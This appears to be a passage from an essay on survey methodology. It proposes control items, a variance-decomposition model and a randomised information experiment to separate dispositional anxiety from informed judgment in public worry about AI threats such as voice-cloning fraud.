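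The list also needs a hazard that nobody could reasonably fear, such as ballpoint pens. An invented chemical would be a worse choice, because a sensible person might assume that pollsters would only ask about it if it was dangerous. Half of the statements should be reassuring, so that agreeing with everything doesn't look like worry. The full 20-statement scale would measure trait anxiety more precisely than the five statements in the French study.

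The researcher could then fit a model that splits the variance in each AI rating into a general part shared with ratings of house fires, a part shared with other new technology, a part shared with other AI threats, and a remainder. In an invented example, the loadings on the three shared factors are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5. Squaring them gives 16%, 9% and 25% of the variance, which leaves a remainder of 50%. Interviewing the same people again a month later would show how much of that remainder is noise. If noise made up 20% of the total variance, the other 30% would be a stable opinion about that particular threat. With 2,000 respondents, the margin of error on a correlation of 0.2 is about 0.04 either way.

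Next, the interviewer would ask what people expect to go wrong, and someone who hadn't seen the ratings would sort the answers. A person who rates AI fraud highest and describes a cloned voice asking for money has given a matching reason. But articulate people can give reasons for almost any rating, so the survey also needs an experiment.

Participants would first guess a figure, such as the share of reported frauds that involve a cloned voice. The researcher would then tell a random half of them the true figure. Those who had guessed too low should become more worried about AI fraud, and those who had guessed too high should become less worried. A change of mood would move both groups in the same direction. The half who don't learn the figure are needed for comparison, because people with extreme opinions tend to give milder answers the second time anyway.

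| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Worry about house fires and burglary predicts most of the stable variation in AI worry | The dispositional reading, especially if trait anxiety predicts it too |
| Ratings of ballpoint pens predict AI worry as well as ratings of house fires do | A habit of choosing high numbers |
| AI worry goes with worry about gene-edited crops but not house fires | A general unease about new technology |
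| Each person's pattern of AI worries is stable and matches their reasons | The judgment reading |
| The true figure changes worry about AI fraud, in the right direction, and nothing else | A judgment that is also informed |
| Habitual worriers and calm people respond equally to the figure, but the worriers still give higher ratings | The mixed reading |

In the last row, Carla's worry might fall from 8 to 6 and Ana's from 5 to 3 after both learn that AI fraud is rarer than they thought. The three-point gap between them would come from their temperaments, and the two-point drop from what they learned.

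The general factor might still reflect people's circumstances, so the survey should also include questions about savings, health and local crime. Frey's research on 5G came closest to this design. Polling companies are unlikely to pay for all of it, but adding questions about house fires and ballpoint pens, plus one reassuring statement, to an ordinary AI poll would take respondents less than a minute.
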